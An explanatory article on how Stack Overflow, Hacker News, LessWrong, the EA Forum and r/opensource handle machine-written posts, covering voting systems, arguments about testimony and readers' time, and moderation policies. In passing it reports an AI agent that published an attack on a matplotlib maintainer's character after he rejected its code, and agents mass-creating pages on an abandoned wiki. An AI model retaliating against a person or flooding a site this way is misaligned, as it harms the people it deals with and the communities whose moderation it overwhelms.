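# Machine-written posts in developer and AI safety forums

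## How technical forums work and how machine-written text enters them

Technical forums are websites where programmers and researchers ask one another questions, argue over news and publish work in progress. Unpaid users write nearly all of the text, and their votes largely decide what other visitors see. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to generate a forum post in seconds with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, essays and code on request. Forums have had to decide how to handle such posts. The best-documented cases are Stack Overflow and Hacker News, which serve software developers, and LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which host much of the public discussion of AI safety.

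### Four sites and their voting systems

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. Joel Spolsky, who founded it with the blogger Jeff Atwood, described its design in *Stack Overflow Launches*, on Joel on Software. Each question should resemble a Wikipedia article on one very narrow programming problem and appear on the site only once. People propose answers, others vote them up or down, and the page lists them by votes, not by date. Spolsky was content for this order to scramble conversations. In his example, a user who is asked a clarifying question by a helper should edit his original question instead of replying with an "answer". The helper should then edit her answer, so that the next visitor finds one clean question with one clean answer. Spolsky expected programmers to rely on such pages for 20 years.

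Votes also earn an author reputation, a running score that unlocks privileges. *What is reputation?*, a help page for Stack Internal, the company's private-team product, calls it a rough measurement of community trust. Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for the whole network, puts the usual threshold for downvoting at 125 points. On Stack Overflow, creating a tag takes 1,500 points, and standing for moderator takes 3,000 and certain badges. Spolsky told newcomers they could earn points quickly by finding a question with several incomplete answers and merging them into one long answer, a task a language model can do in seconds.

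Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups. Users submit links and discuss them, and the Hacker News guidelines allow anything that gratifies "one's intellectual curiosity". According to the Hacker News FAQ, software ranks each story by dividing its points by a power of its age, so a story needs more and more votes to hold its place. A user's karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) does not raise the rank of their posts, but users with enough karma can downvote comments, flag posts as breaking the rules, or vouch for posts that others have wrongly flagged. Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* put the threshold for flagging at 30 karma, which nearly every regular has. Enough flags kill a post, which hides it from most readers. Moderators can overrule both the flags and the ranking.

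Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise better reasoning. AI has since become its main subject. Moderators review each newcomer's first post or comment, and the site's guide for new users warns that standards are particularly high for newcomers who write about AI. Votes count for more when they come from users with more karma. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new account, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000. A few veterans can therefore outvote dozens of newcomers. Comments also have a separate agreement score, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they disagree with its conclusion.

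The EA Forum works in much the same way. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the site's aim, according to its *Guide to norms on the Forum*, is to discuss that question collaboratively. Newer posts and posts with more karma appear higher on the front page, and a moderator checks every newcomer's first contribution there too. A strong vote's weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma, while agreement votes don't affect visibility. Moderators can also move a weak post from the front page to the author's "personal blog", where fewer people will see it.

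A bad post does a different kind of harm on each type of site. Stack Overflow is an archive, and its typical reader arrives from a search engine years later and may copy the code. Hacker News hosts conversations about the news. Its threads close to new comments after two weeks, and most of their value is in the exchange. LessWrong and the EA Forum are for discussing research. Their users publish long arguments under a persistent name and expect others to cite and criticize them, sometimes years later. Readers there want a sound argument, but they also want to know what the author believes and how firmly.

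### From research help to an agent with its own account

People use language models to very different degrees when writing posts. A light use is finding material. The EA Forum's policy on language models (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find statistics on each country's laws about gestation crates (narrow cages for breeding pigs), checks the sources and then cites the figures. A model can also give feedback on a draft. One commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy asked a model what an AI alignment researcher might think of a draft, and reported that the post was "now much better and remains unpublished".

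Light editing comes next. For example, someone who writes English as a second language may have a model correct their grammar. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has models proofread his blog but writes every opinion and every sentence containing "I" himself.

Some authors speak their drafts instead of typing them. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, explained under the March 2026 LessWrong policy that he often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it.

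In heavy rewriting, a person supplies a text and the model writes most of the final sentences. One LessWrong user, who has Anthropic's Claude translate thoughts into "normal speak", compared two of their own comments in the same thread. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the unaided one had 1. A single comparison proves nothing about quality, but it shows why someone might keep using Claude this way. Full drafting leaves more of the writing to the model. In the EA Forum's example, a user gives a model bullet points, asks for a post and publishes the output unedited.

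The most autonomous source of machine-written posts is the AI agent, a language model set up to act on its own. An account named ColonistOne introduced itself on the EA Forum as an AI agent and the chief marketing officer of The Colony, a platform for other agents. The post had −3 karma and no comments. A follow-up by ColonistOne, *Reducing coordination costs in AI agent communities*, announced a template that lets anyone start an agent in three commands. Such an agent browses posts on The Colony, comments on them and upvotes what it finds relevant. On a forum that sorts by votes, the ability to upvote matters as much as the writing. LessWrong admits agents' posts only if a person has put in substantial work and vouches for the result. It makes a narrow exception for an agent with little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

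From here on, *machine-written post* means a post whose wording comes wholly or largely from a language model, whoever supplied the ideas. This includes posts that a model heavily rewrote or fully drafted, and posts by AI agents. An *AI-assisted post* is one that a person worded while using a model for research, feedback or light editing. Cleaned-up dictation counts as AI-assisted if it keeps the speaker's phrasing.

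That condition is hard to check, even for the speaker. LessWrong's moderators accepted Nanda's method, and their detection software had given all four of the posts he listed a score of zero. Another user in the same discussion had written two-thirds of a long series by dictating to Claude and at first saw no loss of quality, but on rereading found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. The user blamed this mostly on a lack of detail in the dictation.

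Editing has no sharp boundary either. A LessWrong moderator placed it somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Co-writing is even harder to classify. The EA Forum's policy describes a user who works with a model to turn a spoken "mind-dump" into bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again. After several rounds, no one could tell which wording came from the user and which from the model.

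Classifying posts as AI-assisted or machine-written by who worded them also leaves out where the reasoning came from. A post counts as AI-assisted if its author accepts a model's faulty reasoning and retells it in their own words, but as machine-written if the author checks every claim and lets the model phrase them. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy raised this objection. It is fair, but moderators have only the text, and a model's wording leaves traces there that borrowed reasoning does not.

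### What a post used to cost

Forums developed on the assumption that a post takes longer to write than to read. The effort of writing filtered what was posted, since few people would spend an evening on an essay they did not care about. A commenter on LessWrong called writing a "proof-of-work", after the computing technique that makes a sender use some processing time so that mass mailing requires a lot of computation.

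In its 2025 policy, LessWrong asked established users who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words. At that rate, a 1,000-word post takes its author 20 minutes, and someone reading 250 words a minute finishes it in four. If a model drafts the same post in half a minute and the user publishes it unread, a reader at that speed spends eight times as long on it as the user did. A moderator would need more than three hours to read fifty such submissions.

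Forums had automated spam before language models. In 2008, Spolsky complained about forum threads in which a quarter of the replies were advertisements posted by bots, but anyone could recognise those at a glance. The EA Forum's moderators now report many posts that look good but, on closer reading, contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas or none. Votes are a weak defence against such posts because somebody has to read a post before voting on it, and readers' time is scarce.

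The clearest examples of the imbalance come from outside the forums, in email and code review. Josh Strange's *I Saw Your HN Comment* (2026) describes emails that praise one of his Hacker News comments and ask an open question in two or three sentences. He would write several paragraphs in reply and then receive a sales pitch. By a count he had Claude make, pitches made up half of such email in 2025 and 88% in 2026 up to early November, though he did not establish how many of them a model had written. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, reported that a surge of low-quality code from AI tools was straining reviewers. The project now requires a human who can show that they understand each change. When the maintainer rejected one agent's code, the agent published an attack on the maintainer's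 character.

Machine-written text outpaced moderation most severely on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Lacsina reported in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that, at the peak, AI agents created about 400 pages a day there while the only administrator deleted about 100. Researchers traced the agents to OpenAI, which had not confirmed the link as of September 2026. The wiki is an extreme case, since a busy forum has thousands of people who vote on and flag posts.

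When a model can write a post, readers can no longer treat effort as evidence that the text is good, though machine-written text isn't necessarily bad. Models can also reduce the work of reading. One commenter on the EA Forum's policy expected that readers may someday want to know that an AI has checked a post before they open it.

### Arrivals and departures

Programmers add machine-written posts to Stack Overflow when they paste in a chatbot's answers. Chatbots also affect the forum when programmers ask them questions instead of posting there, because the archive loses questions that others might have found. People often confuse these two effects.

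The two effects can occur at the same time and obscure each other. Suppose a forum's monthly posts fall from 1,000 to 500 while the machine-written posts among them rise from 50 to 100. The machine-written share rises from 5% to 20%, but the forum has gained only 50 machine-written posts a month and lost 550 human ones. A perfectly enforced ban would remove the 100 machine-written posts without bringing back any of the 550 human ones, unless machine-written posts had driven those people away, which is possible. The EA Forum's moderators have said they would change their policy if valued authors came to find the site less valuable because of AI-generated content.

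People also leave for reasons that have little to do with either effect. In *No comment*, a post on LessWrong's decline, DirectedEvolution (2026) lists several suggested causes, including competition from AI chat, the newsletter platform Substack, the maturing of the community, and an influx of newcomers who care more about AI than about reasoning. DirectedEvolution's own hypothesis is that the site has lost an engaged readership, as leading authors now comment less on one another's work and writing there feels less like joining a conversation.

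### Three policies and the facts they depend on

One view is that forums should keep machine-written text out. Stack Overflow bans it, and Hacker News forbids generated and AI-edited comments. The Hacker News moderator dang wrote in 2025 that the site had never allowed generated comments, even before ChatGPT. A second view, which the EA Forum and LessWrong follow in different forms, is that forums should label the text and let readers decide whether to read it. A third view is that forums should accept machine-written posts and judge them like any others, either on the main site or in a separate place. Some who lean toward this view add a condition. For example, Gwern argues in *LLM acceptable use policy* that a person should improve any AI text before posting it, unless the post presents it as a sample of AI output.

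Part of this dispute is about values. One EA Forum commenter wants to read other people's own words there, even if that means losing some good contributions, while another cares only whether the ideas are good. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can answer: how many posts are machine-written, whether they are worse than the others, and whether moderators or software can reliably tell them apart. Evidence can also show what bans have achieved where forums tried them, and what happens to a community's shared knowledge and reasoning as machine-written text comes in and people leave.

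## The case for keeping machine-written text out

Some people want machine-written posts off their forum because they think the posts are bad. Others would exclude even good ones, because they visit a forum to find out what other people think. The fullest defence of this second view is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Much of its argument would hold even if models wrote better than people.

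### Testimony

Slightly compressed, the argument runs:

1. When people read one another's posts, they care mainly about the thinking that produced the words.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it.
3. So a model's text cannot do the job in a conversation that a person's text does.
4. So people should not share it as though someone wrote it, and readers should not read it that way.

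Benson-Tilsen argues that how a post was written matters even when the text would be identical, because readers do more than take in its sentences. Suppose a researcher writes that she tried a method for reading a model's internal states and that it failed. Her readers assume that she ran the experiment, that she means by "failed" roughly what they would mean, and that she will tell them what went wrong if they ask. Whether her claim holds up also affects how much they trust her on that subject next time. Such a statement is *testimony*, a statement of what the author believes and is ready to answer for. If a model made up the sentence, nobody ran the experiment or can answer questions about it.

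Readers also need to know where a claim started. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their opinion from Eve, so David is relying on one source when he thinks he has two. Similarly, if five forum accounts say a software library is safe, but all five pasted in an answer from the same chatbot, the reader has at most one source, and possibly nobody who has used the library.

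Benson-Tilsen also argues against posting a model's text. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't checked, the author shouldn't post it. An author who has checked it thoroughly has learned enough to write something more interesting, even as a stream of consciousness. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The argument is weakest for authors who have done the checking, because knowing that a result is right doesn't make someone able to explain it well, and plenty of good researchers write badly.

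Commenters mostly attacked the claim that models write without thinking. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, writes code and corrects itself along the way, which looks a lot like an investigation. Benson-Tilsen granted that models have the mental states needed to handle grammar or to know that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but denied that they have the deeper processes that produce new concepts. That claim gets harder to defend as models improve, and a forum would be unwise to base a rule on it. A forum could instead rely on Benson-Tilsen's further argument that even if models turn out to be minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

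LessWrong's moderators relied on this weaker version of the argument in their March 2026 policy. They wrote that nobody needs to be confident that models lack minds, because it is enough that someone else produced the text. They compared posting such text to plagiarism. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misleads readers about what the plagiarist believes. A reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim may learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident at all. Editing by a model can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A model that smooths a paragraph may add a qualifier or swap a word, which changes what the author appears to claim. Authors often miss these changes because they skim typical model prose.

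A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay said that someone who hired a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft would mislead readers in nearly the same way as someone who used a model. The commenter thought ghostwriting had never become a problem on forums only because ghostwriters cost so much more than models.

An author can stand behind words that somebody else chose, as politicians do with their speeches. Neel Nanda, the researcher who dictates his drafts to Gemini, proposed declaring that he stands by the post as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Users with high karma misjudged this less often than new users, but still too often. The moderators gave no figures, which matters because if most authors could judge correctly, a declaration would be enough, and a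 ban would exclude a good deal of honest work.

People also give unreliable testimony. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the aim was for readers to trust that an author would never reread a post and say "it's not what I meant". Another replied that purely human writing doesn't meet that standard. Benson-Tilsen's own admitted mistakes support the objection. Benson-Tilsen got excited about a news article on the decoding of the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, which other people had already "decoded" a dozen times. Benson-Tilsen also shared an alarming report about lead in food supplements without checking the context, which showed that the levels were fine.

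The objection defeats any rule that treats human authorship as a guarantee, but it does less to weaken the claim that human testimony is better on average. Someone who passes on a false report can usually say where it came from, and readers will be warier of that person next time. Readers can also lose trust in an account that posts unread model output, but its owner has put little work into it and can easily start another. A commenter in the same LessWrong thread conceded the point about human writing but said the problem was "much worse with LLM writing". That seems right for unread output, but much less obvious for text that an author has gone through line by line.

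How much this matters depends on what a post contains. A commenter on the essay imagined two LessWrong posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture in arithmetic, which anyone can check by computer. The other is a collection of interviews with Vietnam veterans about human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have produced both, the interviews would be worthless, but the number would keep its value. A LessWrong author's remark that a result surprised her is more like the interviews. An answer on Stack Overflow is often more like the number, since a reader can run the code, so the site's ban needs some justification besides testimony.

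The commenter was thinking of a post that LessWrong had curated (picked out to recommend to readers). Its author, Buck, had generated it with Claude and then substantially edited it. The post included a recollection of spending a lot of time online without supervision as a teenager, and readers could not tell whose recollection it was. They learned it was Buck's only when he published the draft he had written before using the model, which contained the recollection word for word.

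Even if Benson-Tilsen's argument succeeds, it supports something narrower than a ban. Benson-Tilsen objects to people sharing a model's text as though a person wrote it, and a post clearly labelled as machine-written doesn't do that. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes the model's text. A forum that also wants to exclude labelled posts has to show that they do some other harm.

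### Readers' time

One LessWrong moderator was less worried than colleagues about false statements that begin with "I", and cared more that authors, by posting, implicitly vouch that each statement is interesting and belongs in a wider conversation. The effort that a post used to take was some evidence of that. *AI and Programming Language Communities*, by a moderator of Reddit's forum for the Go programming language, reports that people who want help always far outnumber those willing to give it.

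Simple arithmetic shows how machine-written posts could harm the good posts around them. Suppose that reading a post takes 10 minutes, that a good post is worth 30 minutes of the reader's time and a bad one nothing, and that the reader can't tell which is which beforehand. If a share *p* of the posts is good, the average gain from opening one, in minutes, is

30*p* − 10

which is positive only if *p* is more than a third. On a forum with 100 posts, 50 of them good, a reader gains 5 minutes per post, or 500 minutes from reading everything. Now add 100 machine-written posts, 5 of them good. The forum has more good posts than before, but they are 55 out of 200, or 27.5%. Opening a post now costs the reader 1.75 minutes more than it returns on average. A sensible reader stops opening unknown posts, and the authors of the 50 good human posts lose their audience even though their work is as good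 as it ever was.

If one in twenty machine-written posts is good, adding 59 of them would bring the overall share of good posts below a third.

The result depends heavily on readers being unable to tell the posts apart. If a reader can recognise a machine-written post in a minute, they can discard all 100 in 100 minutes, read the rest, and still come out 400 minutes ahead. The forum is a fifth less useful, but nobody has a reason to stop reading. Votes and familiar names also help readers choose what to read, but people who look at new posts before anyone has voted still lose time to the machine-written ones, and readers who stick to names they know will miss good posts by newcomers.

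Readers would keep opening posts if 17 of the 100 machine-written posts were good instead of 5, because the overall share of good posts would then be 33.5%. They would also keep opening them if a good post were worth a full hour, since opening unknown posts would then be worthwhile whenever more than one in six was good. But the harm can also be greater than in the example, which treats a bad post as a waste of 10 minutes. A wrong answer that a programmer copies into working software can waste days.

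A ban that removed exactly the machine-written posts would give readers back the 500 minutes but lose 5 good posts. It is less clear that a real ban could do this. Readers can already skip posts that are easy to recognise as machine-written, so banning those adds little, and moderators can't enforce a ban on posts that nobody can recognise. A ban helps most when moderators are better than ordinary readers at spotting such posts, or when a few minutes of a moderator's time save thousands of readers a minute each.

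There is some evidence of crowding on Show HN, a Hacker News page where users present things they have made. Cnops (2026), in *Is Show HN Dead?*, looked at the data after his own project quickly dropped off the first page. He described the page as busier than ever but "drowning", with changes in both the number of posts and the engagement each one received. He reasoned that people now build more projects in a single weekend, so a project carries less "Proof of Work". This pattern is consistent with crowding, but it doesn't show that readers have given up, because engagement per post would also fall if they divided the same amount of attention among more projects.

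### Writing as part of thinking

Benson-Tilsen also argues that authors lose something when a model writes for them, because writing produces new thoughts. An idea can seem complete until its author tries to put it into words and notices the gaps. Benson-Tilsen compares having a model write to generating a video of one's AI lookalike exercising, which doesn't make the person any fitter. On this view, checking the model's text afterwards is no substitute for writing, because the two are very different.

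If this is right, readers lose as well. The post lacks whatever its author would have discovered while writing it, and labelling it as machine-written doesn't change that. So this argument, unlike the one from testimony, counts against labelled posts too. But the evidence for it is thin. Benson-Tilsen reports an "overwhelming experience" of having new thoughts while writing, which many writers would recognise, but other people may do their thinking at a whiteboard or in conversation. The argument also doesn't count against every use of a model. Nanda, for example, talks his ideas through before Gemini does any rewriting.

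People with little time or weak English have a good objection to keeping machine-written text out. Someone who has worked on a problem for a year in Portuguese has already done a great deal of thinking, and may need help only with the English prose. Someone with one free hour a week may have to choose between a post worded by a model and no post at all, because they don't have the time to write the essay themselves.

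Benson-Tilsen would rather read an author's rough writing than a model's polished version. A reader can learn from a clumsy or even incorrect text if its author was struggling to express something true, because the reader may work out what the author meant. If the model merely expanded a prompt, the author could post the prompt instead. This works for short requests, but a commenter objected that after a long exchange with a model, readers who saw only the prompt could not reconstruct how the output came about. Authors may also doubt that forums welcome rough prose. The LessWrong user has some reason to doubt it, since their comments earned 13 upvotes with Claude's help and 1 without it.

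A forum can ban machine-written posts and still let people use a model to correct their grammar, since the sentences remain their own. Translation is harder to classify, because the model chooses all the English words but the author wrote the original and can answer for it.

### Hacker News

For years, Hacker News banned generated comments under an unwritten rule. The moderator Daniel Gackle (dang) restated it in 2025, linking to his comments from 2020 and 2022. He allowed one exception, the site's own "whoishiring" account. He was reluctant to add the rule to the official guidelines, partly because it arguably followed from the existing ones and partly because the area was unclear and changing fast. He also thought users were handling the problem pretty well. New users could not look the rule up, but he pointed out that the guidelines had never been a complete list of what the site disallows.

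Some users wanted limits even on machine-written text whose source is disclosed. In December 2025 one of them opened an *Ask HN* thread asking whether the guidelines should forbid replies that begin "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". The user complained that long generated texts "get in the way of reading real text from real humans".

In March 2026, the Hacker News moderators added a written rule to the site's guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The rule applies to comments and doesn't settle what should happen to a linked article that a model wrote. Because the stated reason concerns who is talking, a generated comment breaks the rule even if it is correct and useful.

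The ban on AI-edited comments goes further than the testimony argument requires, since an author can check small corrections such as a changed comma. dang defended the ban as protection for the people who use such editing. He had seen many users attacked for running a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar, and he was thinking especially of disabled users and people who worry about their English. He wrote that they don't realise how much they are damaging their own reception. On this argument, the moderators needed to show only that other users react badly to edited comments, not that the comments are worse.

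The reason is kind, but the rule could encourage the hostility that prompted it. People who obey it will avoid some abuse, but hostile readers can now cite an official guideline when they accuse someone. One user in the discussion wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop", because the accusations start pointless arguments and some of the accused are surely innocent. This user typed every comment by hand and used a model mainly to catch slips. The user argued that nobody notices this kind of use, so obviously generated comments may be a small minority of those that involved a model. If so, moderators have based their view of AI editing on its worst examples.

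Another user asked whether getting synonyms from an AI would count as AI editing. The question has no precise answer because, as dang wrote, most of the site's rules have grey areas and moderators deliberately avoid making them exact. He said a written rule mostly gives moderators a basis for explaining how people should use the site, and he expected to apply this one cautiously.

One user joked about training a model on the posts of the moderator, dang, and offering it as a service, and predicted that people who passed their comments through it would get a warmer reception. Dang very much hoped they wouldn't, and guessed that readers would learn to spot the style after a while. He described a "pattern-matching race" in which models train on people's writing while people learn to recognise patterns in the models' writing. In July 2026 he wrote again about readers' aversion to generated text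 and the stigma around it, and about plans for flags that include a reason.

On Show HN, the moderators limit who can post so they don't have to judge the text. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reported in early March that dang, a moderator, was discussing some kind of throttle. He was responding to a request, with more than 600 upvotes, to restrict posting by new accounts. By May, some people who tried to post a project saw a message saying that the site was "temporarily restricting Show HNs because of a massive influx". The message attributed most of the influx to users who didn't yet know the site or its culture, and advised them to become good contributors first.

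The message gave no threshold, so upwindchange asked in *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?* how old an account had to be, or how many points it needed. The project, a program that lets AI operate a web browser, had taken close to a year of work. Nobody in the thread could give a number, and one user had seen new accounts with quite low karma get through. Some suggested emailing the moderators. Another user looked at the project, liked it and offered to post it for upwindchange.

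This kind of limit needs no detector. It also restores some of the effort that models removed, because an account with a good record takes time to build. In the worked example, it would leave readers with fewer posts of unknown quality. But it turns away human newcomers too, including those who have put in the effort that the page is supposed to reward. An established user can vouch for a newcomer, as happened here, but the newcomer has to find one first.

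### r/opensource

Moderators of Reddit's r/opensource, a forum about software that anyone may use and modify, went much further in October 2026. A moderator called Wolvereness closed the forum to projects that use AI, were written by AI or are meant to work with AI, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). The rule covers software as well as posts. Concern for testimony can't justify this part of the rule, because a developer who writes every word of an announcement by hand still breaks it if the program is meant for use with a language model.

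Projects also had to be at least a year old, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors, and the person posting needed a Reddit account at least a year old with significant activity. Anyone who tried to post and then asked for an exception faced a permanent ban, a rule Wolvereness linked to an estimated 20 such messages a day. Like the limits on Show HN, these requirements treat a track record as a sign of effort, but they wrongly exclude projects that one person has built alone. One user's package no longer qualified, even though the user had maintained it alone for nine years without AI and it had more than 300 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

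Wolvereness told people who don't speak English to find another community, because the moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) suggested that moderators could ask for the original text. They could then judge the poster's own words, although somebody would have to read or translate them.

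A user asked how moderators would distinguish projects written by a model from those whose developers had only used one to check for bugs, and Wolvereness replied that there was no objective way. Another moderator, Dan Brown, publicly disagreed with the changes and saw no sign that anyone had consulted the team. He left the team on October 26, citing stress and the escalating dispute, Popular AI reported. A follow-up post that day promised adjustments. Wolvereness also said that Linux would remain welcome, after more than a dozen commenters had asked whether its creator's use of AI now disqualified it, but developers of smaller projects still had no clear test to apply before posting.

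## The case for labelling machine-written text and letting readers choose

Benson-Tilsen's objection doesn't rule out a forum that publishes labelled machine-written text. LessWrong and the EA Forum have tried this. Readers want different things from a forum, and some authors can contribute more with a model's help. A label lets each reader decide whether to read a machine-written post, without anyone having to remove it.

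### What labels are for

A few months before the EA Forum adopted a policy, NickLaing (2026) asked its users, in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, what share of a post's final wording they would accept from a model, regardless of who had the ideas. One user would never let AI write a single sentence. NickLaing's limit was around 30%, roughly where he thinks an author's voice starts to fade. Someone who dictates to Claude every day answered 80%, and another user leaned towards allowing 100% and seeing how it affected the site. The answers show how widely readers disagree, but they are a poor measure of opinion because some people were answering for present models and others for future ones that write well.

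Some authors want a model's help to write in English. A French Canadian told NickLaing that he used to be too nervous to post in English. Now he gives a model his bullet points, gets back English he can trust, and corrects the places where the model has changed his argument.

The user who answered 80% had added a note saying that Claude helped draft the comment. The comment called AI "just an efficiency tool", and NickLaing asked whether the user really believed that. The user replied without AI that the claim was wrong and that Claude had influenced it. The user also lowered the figure to perhaps 70%. The note had given NickLaing more reason to ask.

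Labels could also deal with crowding. In the earlier example, readers gave up on a forum where 100 machine-written posts, 5 of them good, had joined 100 human ones, 50 of them good. If every machine-written post has a label, a reader can skip them all and save the 500 minutes, just as under a perfect ban. The 5 good posts stay up for readers who still want to look for them. At those odds, opening a labelled post is worthwhile if the reader values a good one at more than 200 minutes, as someone working on exactly that problem may.

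NickLaing compared labels to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Another user countered that shoppers need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas a reader has the whole text and can judge it directly. In that user's view, people may think with whatever tools they like, and those who publish garbage will lose their audience. But readers can judge a text only after spending time on it, and they can't tell from the text alone whether its author believes it.

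Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, argued that organisations and the EA Forum should adopt strong disclosure norms. The post opened with a note that Claude and Grammarly had done a light copyedit, a level of disclosure that neither forum later required.

### LessWrong's 2025 rules

Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, established users could write with a model if they added significant value to its output, met a high standard of quality and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out any information they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The moderators said one minute per 50 words was enough to read the text several times and make significant edits. At 250 words a minute, that allows five readings and no editing, so the figure isn't demanding.

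Authors also had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. This condition mattered most in practice, because moderators can recognise a style but can't see how long an author spent on a post.

Most of these conditions did not apply to labelled text. An author could paste a model's unedited output into a collapsible section, as long as the post made sense with the section closed. Someone who had used a model for research could share the whole conversation this way. A post about AI could also quote bad output if the author said how they had generated it and analysed the output itself, and if the rest of the post was substantive.

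LessWrong has a stricter rule for first-time writers, who may not use any AI text in their submissions. The opening of an April 2025 copy of the policy doesn't include this rule, so the moderators probably added it later.

One user, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL English test, protested that their ideas were entirely their own. They said they needed a model to check grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee the result wouldn't look like AI. A moderator replied that non-native speakers may well have gained more from models than others, and that losing the tool would at worst put them back where they were before. Another non-native speaker also disagreed with the protest, and suggested risking a few grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft. The moderators also refuse exceptions for disabilities such as ADHD. They say that the reason for using a model doesn't improve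 the text, and that they have no time to investigate which reasons are genuine.

The policy also lets an AI agent type text and press the submit button, but the primary author must be an existing human account. It makes an exception for information that would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone would prefer to keep it secret. The exception is meant especially for agents the public doesn't know exist. One commenter wanted it to cover posts that benefit animals or AI systems, and another replied that it already did, since many people care about both. The moderators kept this clause when they replaced the rest of the policy.

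### The March 2026 rules

When LessWrong's moderators announced the new rules in March 2026, they admitted that the condition on style had amounted to a ban on using models. They had enforced it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", and they blamed this partly on how they had set up their moderation software.

The new policy defines "LLM output" as any of the following:

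- text that a model wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited

Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited doesn't count as machine-written. Neither does a person's own text about facts, arguments or examples that a model helped to find or develop, but "borrowed language" from the model does count. Code is exempt. The moderators define "substantially" only by saying that they will know it when they see it.

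Read literally, the definition counts a model's draft as LLM output however much a person rewrites it, while a person's draft stays human if the model changes only a little. The rule for model drafts is stricter than the testimony argument requires, because Benson-Tilsen's objection weakens the more a person edits the text.

LLM output must go inside a new kind of content block, whose header shows the model's name. The announcement included one that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and inserted into the draft through the site's new editor. An author can instead use an ordinary collapsible section if it contains only LLM output.

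Software scores the text outside the blocks and rejects a post that scores above a threshold. Before March, it automatically rejected only newcomers' posts, but the moderators then extended it to established users and lowered the threshold. They still expect to turn down most newcomers' posts that consist largely of blocks. Established users may publish such posts if they are confident that people want to read them, but the moderators may tell them to stop if there are too many.

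Under the new policy's written rules, established users can include as much machine-written text as they like if they mark it, and one moderator called the policy almost strictly more permissive than the old one. But people who had ignored the old rules without consequences now face automatic rejection. The March rules were still in force in December, when Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, wrote that the site relies on Pangram, a commercial detector, to enforce them, especially on newcomers' first submissions.

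Some software projects have similar rules. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, lets contributors write code with a model and encourages them to explain how they used it. In discussions about the code, they must label any generated text and keep it out of the main text, for example by putting it in a collapsible section. Like LessWrong, the project is stricter about prose than about code, which makes sense if people can check code by running it but have to take a colleague's explanation partly on trust.

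### Disputed cases

Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts for Gemini to write up, thought the new definition covered several of his popular posts. He wrote that he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog rather than label them as LLM output. He suggested a tag with several options for how much a model had contributed. A moderator replied that a label such as "50% AI written" wouldn't help, because readers still couldn't tell whether the author or the model had supplied a remark like "I was surprised by X".

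The moderators then ruled that Nanda's posts needed no blocks. One moderator, who hadn't thought of dictation when considering the policy, said it was fine to lightly edit a transcript or let a model suggest a different order for the sections. Nanda proposed changing the rule to cover text "written or dictated by a human", and the moderator agreed this seemed reasonable.

The moderators justified the ruling by saying that the posts didn't read like AI, the detector wouldn't have flagged them, and Nanda could defend their claims. None of these reasons appears in the definition, which is about how an author produced the text. A user later complained that the real rule seemed to be an AI detector, "including the one in his head", referring to Oliver Habryka, a site administrator. Authors in Nanda's position can reduce the uncertainty by messaging the moderators before publishing to ask permission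 to leave out the blocks, though a moderator admitted that this would be a bit of a pain.

Text is harder to label when a person and a model have mixed their writing sentence by sentence. One commenter pointed out that good writing of this kind almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. The moderators said that a heavily edited model summary should go entirely in a block labelled "LLM+Human". They granted that the blocks didn't match how people write, and considered letting authors show the prompt or the amount of later editing. But authors and readers would have to learn each extra category.

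A single label for all mixed text also groups very different posts together. One reader almost always found the posts of Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who writes with models, very valuable, even though some sentences sounded machine-written. That reader thought it unfair to put them in a category for people to ignore. Another reader had found that posts with moderate model involvement were never worth the time. Both were relying on their own experience, and neither had compared the posts without knowing how they were written.

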